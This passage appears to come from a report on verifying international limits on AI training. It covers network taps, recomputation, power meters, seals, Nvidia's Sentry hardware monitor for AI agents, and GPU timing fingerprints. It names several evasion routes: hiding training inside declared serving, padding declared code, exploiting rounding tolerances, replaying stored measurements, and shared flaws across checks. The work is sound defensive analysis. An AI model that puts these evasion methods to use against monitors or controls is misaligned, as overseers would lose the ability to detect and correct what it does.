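Step 2 needs random numbers that neither side controls, so the two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol in which both contribute to the result.

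The owner also needs to know that the device doesn't leak secrets to the verifier. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without electronics, gives the owner a copy of everything sent over the line to the verifier. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. Each side still relies on some of its own components, but there is no processor that both must trust.

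The sampling arithmetic is the same as for inspecting FlexHEG enclosures. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. This assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If the owner can make false records that pass the check, a larger sample won't help.

The taps would make it hard to send out the results of a secret training run, but would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the building, since an owner could otherwise bypass the taps by adding a cable or radio link. The proposal is still a design, though they estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

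Taps between individual chips would show more of the computation. Baker and colleagues warn that installing them would require modifying proprietary network hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. If the chips encrypt their traffic, as Blackwell chips do over NVLink, the verifier also needs the keys.

### Recomputing samples of the work

A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier takes one copy and the declared training data, repeats the next training steps on trusted chips, and compares the result with the developer's next copy.

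The results may not match exactly even if the developer is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits. Adding 4 to 100 gives 104, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 108, which it rounds to 110. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes among them. A developer might also construct saved copies that pass the test without having done the training, so the verifier needs further tests to detect these.

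The recomputation can run in a cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the chips and protects them from tampering, while the owner controls what information leaves, so neither side has to trust the other completely.

Both sides still depend on the chips in that cluster. If the verifier uses the same model of chip as the developer, a hidden backdoor could produce the same false result on both. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert the code to run on the verifier's own hardware. The verifier could also emulate the developer's chip in software, but this takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running the real chip, so it suits only very small samples.

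Recomputation checks only the work that a developer has declared. To find undeclared work, a verifier needs evidence about everything the chips did.

### Power and heat

Power meters can provide some of this evidence. The verifier estimates how much power the declared work should use and compares the estimate with the meter reading. An undeclared workload may raise power use, change how it varies over time, or make the declared work look unnecessarily slow.

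*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to the electric current that feeds a GPU. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 NVL that include training hidden in declared serving (answering users' requests). These recordings matter because a method that recognises only declared training would be of little use against an operator who hides it.

The margin of error determines how much computation a cheating owner can hide, so a fixed percentage error becomes more dangerous as data centres grow. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform about 10²¹ useful operations a month, and the owner can divert 5% of its capacity unnoticed. The hidden work comes to 5 × 10²³ operations a month, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 20 months. With 100,000 chips and the same margin, the same run would take two months.

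The verifier has to trust the meter, the wiring around it, and the estimate of how much the declared work should use. A developer could deliberately declare inefficient code and use the spare capacity for something else. But someone who copies the chip's attestation key can't use it to change the reading on a separate meter.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see whether anyone has opened a server. Cameras can show whether anyone moved a chip or interfered with a meter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses tamper-evident cameras in its nuclear inspections, and data centres commonly have security cameras.

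The verifier has to trust that the owner cannot copy the seals and that the inspectors choose their samples at random. A camera has its own firmware, and a secret key if it signs its pictures, so it can fail silently too. But it is much simpler than an accelerator, and the verifier can choose the supplier and take a sample back to a laboratory.

Seals and cameras cannot show what an untouched chip is computing, so they are most useful for protecting taps and power meters, which do respond to the chip's activity.

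Inspectors can also look for chips that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest checking buildings for hidden rooms during construction and tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Satellite images can point inspectors to suspicious sites, but they may miss a data centre that is underground, underwater or split among many small buildings. Inspectors also need the owner to grant access, and the owner needs assurance that they aren't spying. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives accompany the inspectors.

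The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines inspectors, declarations by the operator, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off. This is costly for the owner, but confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing.

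### Nvidia's separate monitoring processor

Nvidia has begun to separate the monitor from the machine it monitors, although not to verify treaties. In October 2026 it presented Sentry, which supervises AI agents (programs that use an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks). *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026), published on 28 September, had already reported on the independent hardware monitoring.

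*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the software runs on the BlueField-4, a network processor separate from the CPU that runs the agent.

1. The BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model, so the agent's requests have to pass through it.
2. A program called DOCA Tower decrypts the traffic and checks each request against a set of rules.
3. Another program, DOCA Argus, reads selected parts of the server's memory to see whether the agent's software is still in its approved state.
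4. If Sentry detects a violation, the BlueField-4 can cut the agent off. Nvidia says this takes milliseconds.

Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records of what the agent did. NVIDIA says elsewhere that Argus reads the server's memory directly and needs no software on the server.

The monitor is therefore independent of the server's software. An agent that takes over the operating system should still be unable to switch Sentry off or rewrite its records, which is an improvement on monitoring software that runs beside the agent.

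Schilling (2026), in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"), points out that Nvidia supplies both the monitored hardware and the hardware that monitors it. A dishonest employee, a stolen signing key or a secret government order could affect both.

The BlueField-4 and Nvidia's GPUs have partly separate histories. Globes' *Nvidia unveils Israel-developed AI agent protection architecture* reports that Nvidia's Israeli research centre developed the BlueField-4, using technology that originated with Mellanox, a company Nvidia bought in 2020. This probably makes the two products less likely to contain the same programming error. A buyer would still need to know whether they share security code, key storage or a firmware-signing service.

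Sentry would also miss much of a large training run. According to the technology reseller WWT, traffic on Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand network, which can connect the servers in a training cluster, goes through other network cards rather than the BlueField-4. Argus can still find information about that traffic in the server's memory, but not the data itself.

The same-maker problem is minor for a company worried about its own agents, because the company already trusts Nvidia's chips. A treaty partner would gain little from Sentry as it stands, because the party it suspects would own the BlueField-4 as well as the GPUs. The partner would want a monitor from a supplier it chose.

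### Identifying a GPU by its timing

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to identify a rented GPU without any key from its manufacturer. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, and the time each one takes to reach a given part of memory depends on its position on the chip. An ordinary customer's program can measure these delays and combine them into a map. The customer records the map once and later checks whether the GPU still matches it.

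Tests on five rented GPUs gave these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the map stay the same? | On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% |
| Can it tell two GPUs apart? | It distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy |
| Can it identify the type of GPU? | The V100, H200 and B200 each showed a different memory layout |
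| Can network delays locate the machine? | They placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations |

The 100% figure is of limited value because the two cards are different products, with 170 and 188 streaming multiprocessors, and a customer could tell them apart by counting these. A verifier needs to distinguish two cards of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. The location result also depended on having reference computers nearby. In another test, with only distant ones, the delays alone could narrow the machine's location only to a continent.

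Combining the map with the location check is difficult because the map is not secret. Alpay and Alpay argue that an owner could not forward a challenge to a different GPU in an approved country, because that GPU would have the wrong map. However, the owner can measure the original GPU's map once and have any computer send the stored numbers. The certificate contains hashes of the measurements, which show that nobody changed the numbers afterwards but not that a GPU produced them.

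The network delays also do not measure the distance to the GPU. The tightest distance limit for the B200 came from a reply that took 0.79 milliseconds, while a full sweep of the GPU's memory takes about 2.5 seconds. That reply came from the server's network connection, and the GPU could be somewhere else.

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the method does not prove the firmware is sound, and that an owner can refuse to run the test or cut the power. They recommend it for cooperative hosts. It could help a customer notice that a careless provider has supplied the wrong type of card, and it works on cards without confidential computing. It also has an advantage over ordinary attestation, because someone who has stolen a manufacturer's key but never had access to the GPU would not know its map.

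### When checks fail together

Suppose three independent checks each have a 0.2 chance of missing a violation. The chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 chance of a shared flaw that disables all three. The chance of missing the violation becomes:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072

This is about 13 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. The numbers are invented, but they show which improvements are worth making.

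| Arrangement | Chance of missing the violation |
|---|---|
| Three checks, no shared flaw | 0.008 |
| Three checks, all exposed to the shared flaw | 0.1072 |
| Ten checks, all exposed to it | Just over 0.1 |
| Two checks exposed to it and one separate | 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.0272 |

Adding seven more checks of the same kind to the original three barely reduces the risk, but replacing one of the three with a check that does not share the flaw cuts it by about three-quarters.

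Checks that look separate can share a flaw. A location check, a workload record and a licence provide different information, but if they all run on one GPU, a single firmware flaw could defeat all three. Using chips from two manufacturers does not help against a flaw in Caliptra if both build in the same version of it.

The keys for the accelerator and its monitor should also be separate. If one company's root certificate authenticates both devices, anyone who steals the matching private key could forge both identities. A verifier can avoid this by using a monitor whose keys come from a different organisation, or by adding evidence that involves no keys, such as interviews or readings from a simple power meter.

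Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". That is fair for an interview and a network tap, but less certain for network taps and power sensors, because their data could go to the same trusted cluster for analysis. A flaw in that cluster could cause both to miss a violation. Using separate clusters with different chips would reduce that risk, at extra cost.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest owner 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A treaty therefore needs a measured response to a single alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown.
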